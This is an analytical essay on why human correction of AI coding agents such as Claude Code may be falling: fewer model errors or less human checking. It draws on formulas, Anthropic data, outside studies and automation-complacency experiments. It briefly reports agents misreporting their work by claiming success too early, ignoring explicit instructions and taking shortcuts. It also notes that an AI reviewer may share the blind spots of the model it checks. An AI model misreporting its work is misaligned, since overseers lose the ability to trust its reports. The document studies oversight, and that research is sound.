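# When people correct AI less often: better models or less checking?

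## Why a falling correction rate has two readings

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands, edits files and tests its own work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The agent sends a task to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), carries out the action the model proposes, such as searching the project's files or running its tests, and sends back the result. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Depending on the settings, the agent either asks a person for permission before sensitive actions or carries out every action without asking. The person can interrupt at any point.

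Many agents finish a task by opening a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that is reviewed before anyone merges it. In code review, a developer reads the change and approves it, asks for revisions or rejects it. Agents now take part in this process on a large scale. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main public host for code, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 21, 2026. Their estimate for the end of May was 32% to 38%. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests written by five agents.

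As use grows, some of the people supervising AI systems correct them less often. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports such a fall among the company's own staff. The correction rate could fall because the models make fewer mistakes, or because people check less and so notice fewer of them. Both can also happen together, in any proportion.

### The quantities

The correction rate is the share of AI outputs or sessions in which a person rejects, fixes, redirects or takes over the work. Three other rates lie behind it. The error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The checking rate, *v*, is the share of outputs that a person examines, and the detection rate, *d*, is the share of the errors in examined outputs that the person notices. Multiplying *v* by *d* gives the catch rate, the share of all errors that people catch. An escaped defect is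 an error that passes every check and reaches the finished product. Per output, then:

corrections = *e* × *v* × *d*

escaped defects = *e* × (1 − *v* × *d*)

The two add up to *e*, since people either catch an error or miss it. The formulas assume that people check good and bad outputs equally often. A developer who reads the risky changes and accepts the trivial ones unread will catch more errors than the formulas predict. In that case, *v* should be the share of wrong outputs that the developer checks.

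People also reject work that was correct. They misread it, or dislike its style, or change their minds about what they wanted. If *f* is the share of examined correct outputs that a person rejects, the first formula gains a term:

corrections = *e* × *v* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *v* × *f*

Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs are wrong, and people examine 80% of all outputs, notice 75% of the errors they examine, and reject 5% of the good work they examine. They then correct 12 errors and make about 3 unnecessary corrections. If the models pick up the house style, or the reviewers grow more tolerant, those 3 corrections disappear and the correction rate falls by a fifth, even though the models make as many errors as before. The rest of this section sets *f*, the share of examined good work that people reject, to zero, which makes the correction rate look like a better measure than it is.

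Neither *v* nor *d* is easy to observe. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers working with an agent watched it in real time for 95% of the responses that changed code, but reviewed the diff, the line-by-line record of changes, after only 67%. Either figure could count as a checking rate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer and found that people reading its log of steps missed small errors with large effects. So *d* can be well below 100% even when someone examines everything.

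### One fall, three histories

Suppose 20 out of 100 changes are wrong and the catch rate is 60%, so people make 12 corrections and 8 defects escape. Some months later, they make only 6 corrections per 100 changes. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Wrong changes | Catch rate | Corrections | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Errors halved | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
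| Catch rate halved | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Some of each | 12 | 50% | 6 | 6 |

The correction count is 6 in every later row, while the number of defects in the product ranges from half the old figure to nearly double. Any combination of wrong changes and catch rate that multiplies to 6 would give the same count. If 14 changes are wrong and people catch 6 of them (43%), 8 escape, the same number as before. So when corrections halve, the product has fewer defects only if errors fell by more than 30%, and we can't tell from the correction count whether they did.

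These are rates, and the number of changes matters too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency where AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

A second measurement can distinguish better models from less checking. One method is to plant known errors and measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers who made 6 corrections also caught 60% of the planted errors, there were about 10 real errors; if they caught 30%, there were about 20. The other method is to count the errors reviewers missed, using bug reports and later repairs. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the count of missed errors will be too low when the flaws are latent. Latent flaws, which include most security weaknesses, don't show when the program runs normally.

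### When skipping the check is the sensible choice

A drop in checking need not be a lapse. Let *k* be the cost of checking one output, and *L* the loss from a missed error, over and above what it would have cost to fix the error at once. A check finds an error with probability *e* × *d*, so on average it saves *e* × *d* × *L*. It pays only if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*, or equivalently *e* > *k* / (*d* × *L*).

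Suppose a check takes *k* = 5 minutes and catches an error with probability *d* = 0.75, and each missed error loses *L* = 100 minutes. Checking then saves time only if the error rate is above 6.7%. At an error rate of 8%, a user who knows the rate and follows this rule checks all 100 outputs, corrects 6 errors and misses 2. This takes 700 minutes, 500 for the checks and 200 for the misses, compared with 800 for checking nothing. A new model then lowers the error rate to 6%. Checking everything would now take 650 minutes and checking nothing takes 600, so the user stops checking. The user saves 100 minutes compared with before and corrections fall from 6 to zero, but escaped defects rise from 2 to 6.

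Factory inspection has had the same rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed it in 1986, according to Michel Baudin's blog (2017). Under his rule, a factory inspects every piece if the share of defectives is above the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspects none if the share is below that ratio. Deming's version leaves out *d*, so it in effect assumes that inspectors find every fault.

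Real reviewers can also vary how long they spend checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the worker choose how many minutes to spend on each draft, and assumes that the chance of not yet having found a defect shrinks exponentially with time. In the paper's example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair, and 600 to deal with if it ships. Checking is then worthwhile only if the model's error rate is above about 0.85%. Whenever it is, a worker with accurate beliefs ships defects in about 0.85% of drafts, regardless of the model's exact error rate. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, corrections drop from about 19 per hundred drafts to about 9 and checking time drops from about 16 minutes per draft to 12, but just as many defects ship. This exact constancy depends on the exponential assumption, and with other detection curves the share of drafts that ship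 with defects would vary somewhat with the error rate. Still, the example shows that a fall in corrections can come entirely from better models without improving what reaches the user.

Some evidence suggests that people do weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the stakes were higher.

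They may still get *L* wrong, because in software the next piece of work builds on any uncaught mistake. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that when an agent carried on from a single unverified mistake of its own, the failure rate on the next request's own tests rose by 18 percentage points on average, nearly tripling. A developer who counts only the work of repairing the original mistake will set *L* too low and stop checking too soon.

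The loss from a missed error may also fall on someone other than the reviewer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, for an employer whose gains and losses differ from the worker's own. Even though the worker has no bias or false beliefs, small differences in the ability to detect errors can abruptly move a worker from checking delegated work to not checking it, and the employer can end up worse off than it was without AI. Using the numbers above, suppose a missed error loses the company 1,000 minutes, of which the reviewer bears 100. The reviewer stops checking when the error rate falls to 6.7%, but the company would want the checks to continue until it falls to 0.67%.

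### Calibration, complacency and bias

All of this assumes that the user knows the error rate. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability. *Trust in automation*, a psychology review by Lee and See, defines overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do and distrust as trust that falls short of it.

Automation complacency means monitoring a usually reliable machine less closely than its remaining errors warrant. The idea came from reports on aviation accidents and incidents, and psychologists later tested it in laboratory experiments on people monitoring such machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of one's own judgment or other evidence. Roughly, complacency lowers the checking rate and bias lowers the detection rate. A reviewer shows bias, for example, when they see an odd line in a diff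 and assume the agent's choice is correct. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Complacency means checking less than the errors warrant. The user above who stops checking at a 6% error rate is not complacent, but an otherwise identical user who stops at 20% is. Showing that someone is complacent therefore requires knowing the error rate and the stakes as well as how often they check.

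Lijo also tested how overtrust alone affects corrections, using AI reviewers instead of people. A Claude model reviewed 40 short financial briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, and could look up the true figures at a stated cost. When told the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer corrected all 12. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and corrected only 3 of the wrong figures. The result is weak evidence about human reviewers, because the reviewer was a language model with the costs written into its instructions. But it does isolate the second reading, because the reviewer saw the same briefs each time and only its belief about the error rate changed.

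Users have to check an AI's outputs to form an accurate belief about its reliability. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, a user who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 6.7% needs to audit 44 outputs in a row without finding an error, all on the same kind of task. After that, the user stops checking and so stops collecting the information that would reveal a decline in performance. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) concludes that, as agents improve, occasional checks become more useful for keeping trust calibrated than for catching errors.

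The three rates also affect one another. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so a fall in *e* may also lower *d*. If *d* falls from 0.75 to 0.5 in the example, the threshold below which checking isn't worthwhile rises from 6.7% to 10%. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School also find that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Better models can therefore cause less checking, so it is probably a mistake to treat the two as rival explanations.

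### Other reasons for a fall

The correction rate can also drop when neither the models nor anyone's habits have changed. The simplest case is easier work. If an agent gets 10% of routine tasks wrong and 40% of hard ones, and the routine share of its work goes from half to four fifths, the overall error rate falls from 25% to 16% with the same model. (The reverse happens too. People who hand over harder tasks as models improve will hide some of the improvement.)

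The correction rate can also fall because the mix of users changes. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of an Anthropic report on its agent Claude Code, reports that users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. If newcomers went from half of all turns to four fifths, the average would fall from 7% to 5.8% even if no one changed their behavior. Interruptions are also only one form of checking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that share rises with experience. So experienced users approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt more often. Across roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*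 (2026) found that sessions succeeded more often the more the user knew about the subject, so an influx of experts could also lower the correction rate.

The correction rate can fall because people have moved their checks to a stage it doesn't cover. Recent work summarised in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) suggests that experienced developers steer agents by writing prompts, approving plans and validating results, and don't read the code line by line. One developer's weekly output had risen from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, more than most people could read carefully. If a developer fixes an error in the plan before the agent writes any code, a log of rejected code won't include that correction.

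If a test exposes a fault and the agent repairs it before anyone looks, people have less to correct because the product is better. How much better depends on where the tests came from. Developers rarely write tests before prompting an AI tool, and tests that a model generates along with the code are no longer independent evidence that the code is right, as *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a missed error.

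Other AI systems now review code too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when the checker and the author of the work share the same weaknesses, the amount of checking can look stable while more errors get past. An AI reviewer's effect on the human correction count depends on which errors it removes. In the earlier example, people would catch 12 of the 20 wrong changes. If the reviewer removes 10 of the 20 at random, people correct about 6 and about 4 escape. If it instead removes 10 of the 12 that people would have caught, people correct 2 and 8 escape, as many as without the reviewer. The correction rate falls further in the second case, even though the reviewer hasn't improved quality.

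Gaps in logging can also lower the measured rate. Agents usually mark their work, for example by listing themselves as co-author of a change, but Robbes and colleagues note that users can turn all such marks off. If the teams that correct agents most also hide the marks, the measured rate falls. A developer who closes the session and repairs the code by hand has also corrected the agent, but the session's record may show a success.

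Finally, an agent that runs its own code will remove many crude faults, such as code that does not compile, before anyone reads it. The errors that remain may be harder to see, so *d* can fall even if reviewers read as carefully as before. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the most common cause of failure for all models but one was that the agent broke behavior that the request did not involve. A diff lists the lines that changed, but the damage may be apparent only in a part of the program that the reviewer had no reason to open.

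## Anthropic's record of engineers correcting Claude less often

In *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic also reported that its staff had corrected Claude, redirected it or taken over mid-task steadily less often over the previous year, even on open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic treats this decline as clear evidence of quality and concludes that "Claude writes code that works."

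That conclusion follows only if engineers still catch about the same share of errors as they did a year ago. The essay has no figures for how many outputs engineers examine or how many errors they miss, so evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere.

### How Anthropic scores a session

Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted "without requiring corrections". On open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such problem, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting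 and confirmed a fix.

In that case, nobody had to read code to know whether Claude had succeeded, because they could see whether jobs crashed. Many open-ended tasks have no such test, and for them the success rate is poor evidence about why corrections fell, because the absence of corrections is part of the definition of success. If an engineer stops looking for mistakes and so doesn't correct one, the session counts as a success unless the judge finds it.

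How much this matters depends on the judge. Let *e* be the share of sessions with an error, *c* the share of those errors that the engineer corrects, and *j* the share of the uncorrected ones that the judge notices unaided. Leaving aside needless corrections,

failed sessions = *e* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *j*]

Failures on open-ended problems fell from 74% to 24%. Suppose first that the judge notices nothing the engineer missed, so *j* is zero. If 80% of sessions contained an error throughout, the whole drop could occur because engineers went from catching about 93% of errors to catching 30%. A fall in both the error rate and the catch rate could also produce it. If errors halved to 40% of sessions and engineers caught 60% of them, failures would again be 24%, but sessions with an uncaught error would have risen from 6% to 16%.

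A better judge rules out the first of these histories. Even if engineers correct nothing, the judge marks *e* × *j* of the sessions as failures. The error rate must have been at least 74% at the start, so if it never changed, the failure rate could not drop below 0.74 × *j*. If *j* is above about a third, the failure rate could only have fallen to 24% if errors became less common. That threshold is higher if some of the early corrections were needless. Anthropic gives no estimate of *j*. The judge is also a Claude model and may miss the same things as the Claude model that did the work.

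The definition of success can greatly change the measured success rate. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, Anthropic scored about 400,000 customer sessions using several definitions. Sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task were at least partly successful 91% to 92% of the time. When Anthropic also required full success and hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed work, the figure was 28% to 33%. Many sessions that met only the looser standard may have gone well without leaving proof in the transcript, but a judge working from the transcript can't know whether they did.

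### Signs of better models that don't depend on corrections

Some of Anthropic's other measurements don't depend on how closely its engineers supervise Claude. For one of them, the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

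METR, an outside evaluation organisation, spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models are improving and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that the models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is good support for a falling error rate on tasks with clear answers, but not much evidence of how carefully anyone reviews Claude's work.

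To test models on open-ended work, which is harder to score, Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The judge preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor, and on 127 others where it was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Even so, the models were tested on the same moments, so a change in how researchers supervise can't have produced the rise from 51% to 64%. That rise is also much smaller than the 50-point increase in session success, although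 the two scales aren't comparable.

So Claude has very probably become less error-prone on any given task, but that may not explain all of the fall in corrections. Engineers may also have offset part of the gain by giving Claude harder tasks.

### Inside the company: fewer interventions and much more code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, gives the most direct figures on corrections. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in an internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on employees' most difficult tasks doubled. The higher success rate does not rule out that engineers were simply checking less. Less checking would not by itself produce better results, but a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded, so an error that both the engineer and the model missed would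 have lowered the intervention count and raised the success rate. The two figures also cover different work, since the interventions are averaged across sessions and the success rate is for the hardest tasks only.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) had already found a similar change in internal transcripts between February and August 2025. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The longest run of actions without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2, and the estimated difficulty of tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. If that estimate is right, easier work does not explain the fall in human turns. The two analyses can't be combined into a single series. For August 2025, one reports 4.1 human turns per transcript and the other reports 5.4 interventions per session, so they must have counted different things or sampled different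 sessions. A human turn is also not always a correction, since it can be an answer to a question or the next request.

For the same study, 132 engineers and researchers filled in a survey and 53 of them gave interviews. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude, and they described validating its output, particularly when the stakes were high. By their own account, then, many employees were still checking Claude's work in August 2025, though the answers weren't anonymous and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Some also described trusting Claude more as they used it. One engineer compared it to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed on their daily commute, trusting it to account for the alternatives. This kind of trust means less checking, which may well be sensible. Others worried that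 they were losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude. If so, they would notice fewer errors even if they read just as much of its output.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had doubled the time they spend on review, each line would now get a quarter of the review time it got then. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who modelled what the eightfold figure implies for productivity, thinks some of the extra code is wordier or barely useful. He adds that if AI speeds up coding enough, researchers will no longer have time to read any of the code, which could make it even more bloated.

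Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck, which suggests that its engineers haven't simply stopped checking, because changes are still waiting for review. But a backlog also pressures reviewers to work faster. The Claude Code team appears to handle this by focusing on the most important changes. Willison (2026), who interviewed two of its members on stage, reports that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside Slack, lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests, and that people still manually review critical changes. If routine changes get less human attention than critical ones, people can check much less overall without an equally large drop in the share of serious errors they catch.

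The company's automated Claude reviewer adds a further check. Anthropic tested it retrospectively and estimated that, if it had read every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused incidents on claude.ai, the chatbot's website, before they reached users. These bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so the test measures how well the reviewer catches errors that people missed. It doesn't show whether incidents per change have gone up or down, which would be the most helpful figure here, and Anthropic doesn't mention how many false alarms the reviewer raised. If the session judge were equally good at finding missed errors, *j* would be about a third, the threshold above which fewer errors become the only explanation.

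### What changes as users gain experience

Anthropic's customers generate far more data than its staff do. Among customers who signed up after September 19, 2025, the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rises from 20% for new users to more than 40% by the 750th session. Interruptions also rise, from 5% to 9% of turns.

The growth in automatic approval is consistent with growing trust, though part of it may only be people getting round to changing a setting, because Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. Carelessness is a harder explanation to support, because experienced users interrupt Claude nearly twice as often as new users. Anthropic's autonomy report interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. A user who approves actions one at a time can refuse a bad one before it happens,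 and so has less reason to interrupt. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more often while making either more or fewer corrections in total. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also bring harder tasks.

Interruptions are a rough measure of correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who had enough help to continue alone. If those proportions hold for experienced users, only about 3% of their turns contain an interruption that corrects Claude.

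Data from Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, are less reassuring. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic believes both percentages are too high, if anything. One explanation it offers is that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. The companies may also review the finished work somewhere Anthropic can't observe. But someone weighing the likely harm from a mistake would usually want more supervision on the complex tasks, which the models find hardest.

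### Releases or experience?

The timing of the decline could help show whether people correct Claude less because it makes fewer errors or because they have come to trust it. If it makes fewer errors, corrections should drop when a better model comes out, whereas growing trust should reduce them over weeks as each user gains experience, even while the model stays the same.

Anthropic made a similar argument about how long Claude Code works before it stops. Most turns are short, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasoned that it would have jumped sharply at each launch if it depended purely on what the models could do. The company suggested that heavy users were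 building trust and trying more ambitious tasks while the product kept improving.

The argument works against the idea that new models alone caused the change and did so immediately, but it is otherwise fairly weak. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which spreads any jump over a week. Users may take longer than that to switch models and discover what a new one can do, so a real gain in capability could look gradual. Trust can also jump, if a launch announcement persuades people to leave the agent alone for longer. And improvements to the software around the model arrive daily, so even gains in capability need not coincide with model releases.

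After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the user base doubled between January and mid-February and people came back from the holidays with more narrowly defined work projects. If changes in users and tasks can shorten the longest turns, they could also have helped lengthen them earlier.

The test also measures run length instead of the correction rate. A proper version would measure corrections and vary one thing at a time, as in the table.

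| Comparison | If the model makes fewer errors | If users trust it more |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the same experience on similar tasks, just before and after a release | Corrections drop | Little change |
| New and experienced users of the same model in the same week, on similar tasks | Little difference | Experienced users correct less |

Anthropic's published figures come closest to the second row, and there the interruptions contradict the simple trust account. But the figures don't hold the model fixed. Everyone in that sample had joined after September 19, so a person's later sessions also tended to run on later models. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, since those who found Claude unreliable may have stopped using it long before. The internal interventions would be the natural data for the first row, but Anthropic has given only their starting and final values, 5.4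 and 3.3, which aren't enough to tell whether the fall came in steps.

### Fewer sessions spent fixing code

In the 400,000 customer sessions, the share devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Some of this drop may be because Claude now breaks less, since success rates rose over the same period. But people could equally have written the broken code, in which case a session spent fixing it isn't evidence about Claude's mistakes.

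The share of sessions spent fixing code can also fall because other uses grew. If 33 of 100 sessions are for fixing code, and the other 67 grow to 141 while the fixing sessions stay at 33, fixing falls to 19% of sessions even though as much code needs repair as before. Other uses did grow faster. The share of sessions spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for data analysis and writing roughly doubled to 20%.

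Anthropic also assigns each session to a single main activity, so a session in which Claude builds a feature, breaks something and repairs it counts as building. Fewer separate repair sessions could mean that agents increasingly find and fix their own faults as they go, which would be a real improvement, or that users increasingly fail to notice the faults. Anthropic can't tell which happened, because its data end before anyone keeps or discards the code.

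### How much agent code developers keep

Outside researchers have followed the code further. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The logging tool links each session to the resulting commits (saved changes in a project's history) and records which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote.

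In the September 2026 version of the dataset, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into a commit, and developers deleted most of the rest. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in their next message in another 45.7%, usually with a correction or a report that something had failed. Because they pushed back this way about ten times as often as they interrupted, Anthropic's interruption figures would cover only a small part of these developers' corrections.

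*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survival rate of 44% and pushback in 41% of turns for the dataset's first release, in April. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that developers now keep more of the code and push back slightly more often, which would be odd if they had stopped paying attention. But the sample roughly tripled between the two measurements, so the differences may reflect who joined more than any change in agents or habits.

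Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code. The share of such sessions in the dataset rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Developers keep 65.0% of the agent's code when vibe coding and 55.9% when they write part of the code themselves. The researchers note that developers may keep more code when vibe coding because the agent's output is better or because they check it less closely.

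The researchers also ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known patterns of security weakness, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe coding introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per committed line as code that people wrote alone, and about 3.2 times as many as code that people and agents wrote together. So developers accepted more of the code in the sessions where it was less secure. At least for flaws of this type, lower scrutiny is the better explanation of the higher acceptance. This isn't proof, because vibe coders may differ from other developers in skill or in the kind of software they build, and Semgrep finds only the weaknesses it has patterns for.

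The growth of vibe coding can therefore raise acceptance while lowering security. If its share of agent-assisted code rose from 20% to 50%, and the survival and vulnerability rates within each way of working stayed the same, overall survival would rise from about 58% to 60%. Vulnerabilities per line would rise by nearly half.

Tang and colleagues found a fall in corrections similar to Anthropic's in a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, which includes some of the SWE-chat data. They used a language model to identify episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The rate of these episodes fell over time, but a growing share of them involved the agent breaking an explicit instruction or misreporting its own work, for example by claiming success too early.

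The shift in the mix of complaints could reflect either better models or less checking. Complaints would change this way if agents had got better at writing code but not at following instructions, and in much the same way if developers read less of the code. A developer can often tell from the conversation that Claude ignored an instruction, whereas a faulty line of code may come to light only if someone reads or tests it. People who stopped reading the code would therefore still complain about broken instructions but complain less about bugs. The misreporting matters in its own right, because a developer who relies on the agent's summary instead of the code will miss whatever the summary gets wrong.

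*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms, comparing those that had adopted AI tools with those that had not yet adopted them. After firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's record, since adopting agents is a different change from replacing one model with a better one. But it does mean that corrections could fall during sessions while rising at review, and Anthropic's session data would not include the corrections made at review.

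### When Claude Code got worse

If people still notice errors, corrections should rise when quality drops. Anthropic unintentionally provided a test of this early in 2026. Stella Laurenzo, who directs the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, complained publicly in April that Claude Code had deteriorated since February and that her team no longer trusted it with complex engineering. Tech Newsday's *Developers report declining reliability in Anthropic's Claude Code tool* (2026) summarises the team's analysis of 6,852 sessions. Claude's average number of file reads before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to two. Signs that it was stopping early, avoiding responsibility or taking shortcuts had risen from zero to about 10 a day by late March. The team switched to another provider.

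These counts measure the agent's behavior, not the team's corrections. The team used a script to search the logs for tell-tale phrases, according to *Issue*, a long Hacker News thread about the complaint. Boris Cherny, replying there for the Claude Code team, disputed part of the analysis. He wrote that a February update had hidden the model's reasoning from users without reducing it, and that the lack of reasoning in the saved logs had probably skewed the analysis. But he confirmed two changes that affected how long Claude thinks. Since February 9 the model had set its own thinking time, and in early March the default effort had dropped to medium.

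Anthropic conceded more later in April. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The lower default effort lasted from March 4 to April 7. A bug introduced on March 26 made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10. An instruction to write more briefly, added on April 16, hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. So Claude Code was worse for many users for several weeks, for reasons unrelated to how much they trusted it.

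Some users did correct Claude more. One wrote in the forum thread of continuously interrupting it to object that it had not done what was asked. Another compared a week of messages to Claude with the previous three weeks and found that the share containing swear words had more than doubled. "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," this user concluded. These users volunteered their accounts in an angry thread, and others there had noticed nothing wrong, including one whose team reviews every step. But together with Laurenzo's analysis, the complaints count against the most pessimistic view, that users would accept whatever the agent produced.

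The reaction was still slow and uneven. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could hardly distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Neither internal use nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the March 26 bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other, a change in how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external versions. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and ignored instructions. Those failures are easy to see, and a similar rise in hidden security flaws might have produced no complaints.

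The March 26 bug is also an escaped defect in Anthropic's own product. It got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change with access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better models can therefore raise the catch rate as well as lower the error rate, at least in this instance.

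Anthropic could answer the question more precisely with its logs from those weeks. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and only between March 26 and April 10. The company could measure how much corrections rose in those sessions, compared with similar ones before March 26 and with sessions that were never idle. It could also run Claude on a fixed set of tasks with and without the bug to measure how much the error rate rose. If corrections rose much less than errors, that would mean users were missing many of the new mistakes.

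## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring reliable machines

Anthropic can only estimate afterwards how often Claude was wrong. Psychologists who study automation build the machine themselves and decide when it fails, so they know how many failures there were to catch. If people catch fewer failures while the machine fails as often as before, the drop can't be due to a better machine.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand, similar to steering, and managed fuel, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice the malfunctions that the routine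 missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either low or high. For the others, it alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those using automation with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

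In these experiments, the error rate *e* in the correction formula is the share of malfunctions that the routine missed. The experimenters set this rate, so they can measure the catch rate directly from the participants' detections. Suppose the routine misses 20 of every 100 malfunctions, and a participant catches 15 of those 20 at first and 8 later. A log of the participant's catches would look the same if the participant still caught three quarters of the misses but the routine had improved and now missed only about 11. Because the experimenters know that the routine still missed 20, they can tell that the participant's catch rate fell from 75% to 40%.

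Researchers know less about why participants missed the failures. Participants may not have looked at the display, which would lower the checking rate *v*, or they may have looked without noticing the failures, which would lower the detection rate *d*. Complacency of this kind probably lowers *v*, because participants had little trouble seeing the failures when monitoring was their only task.

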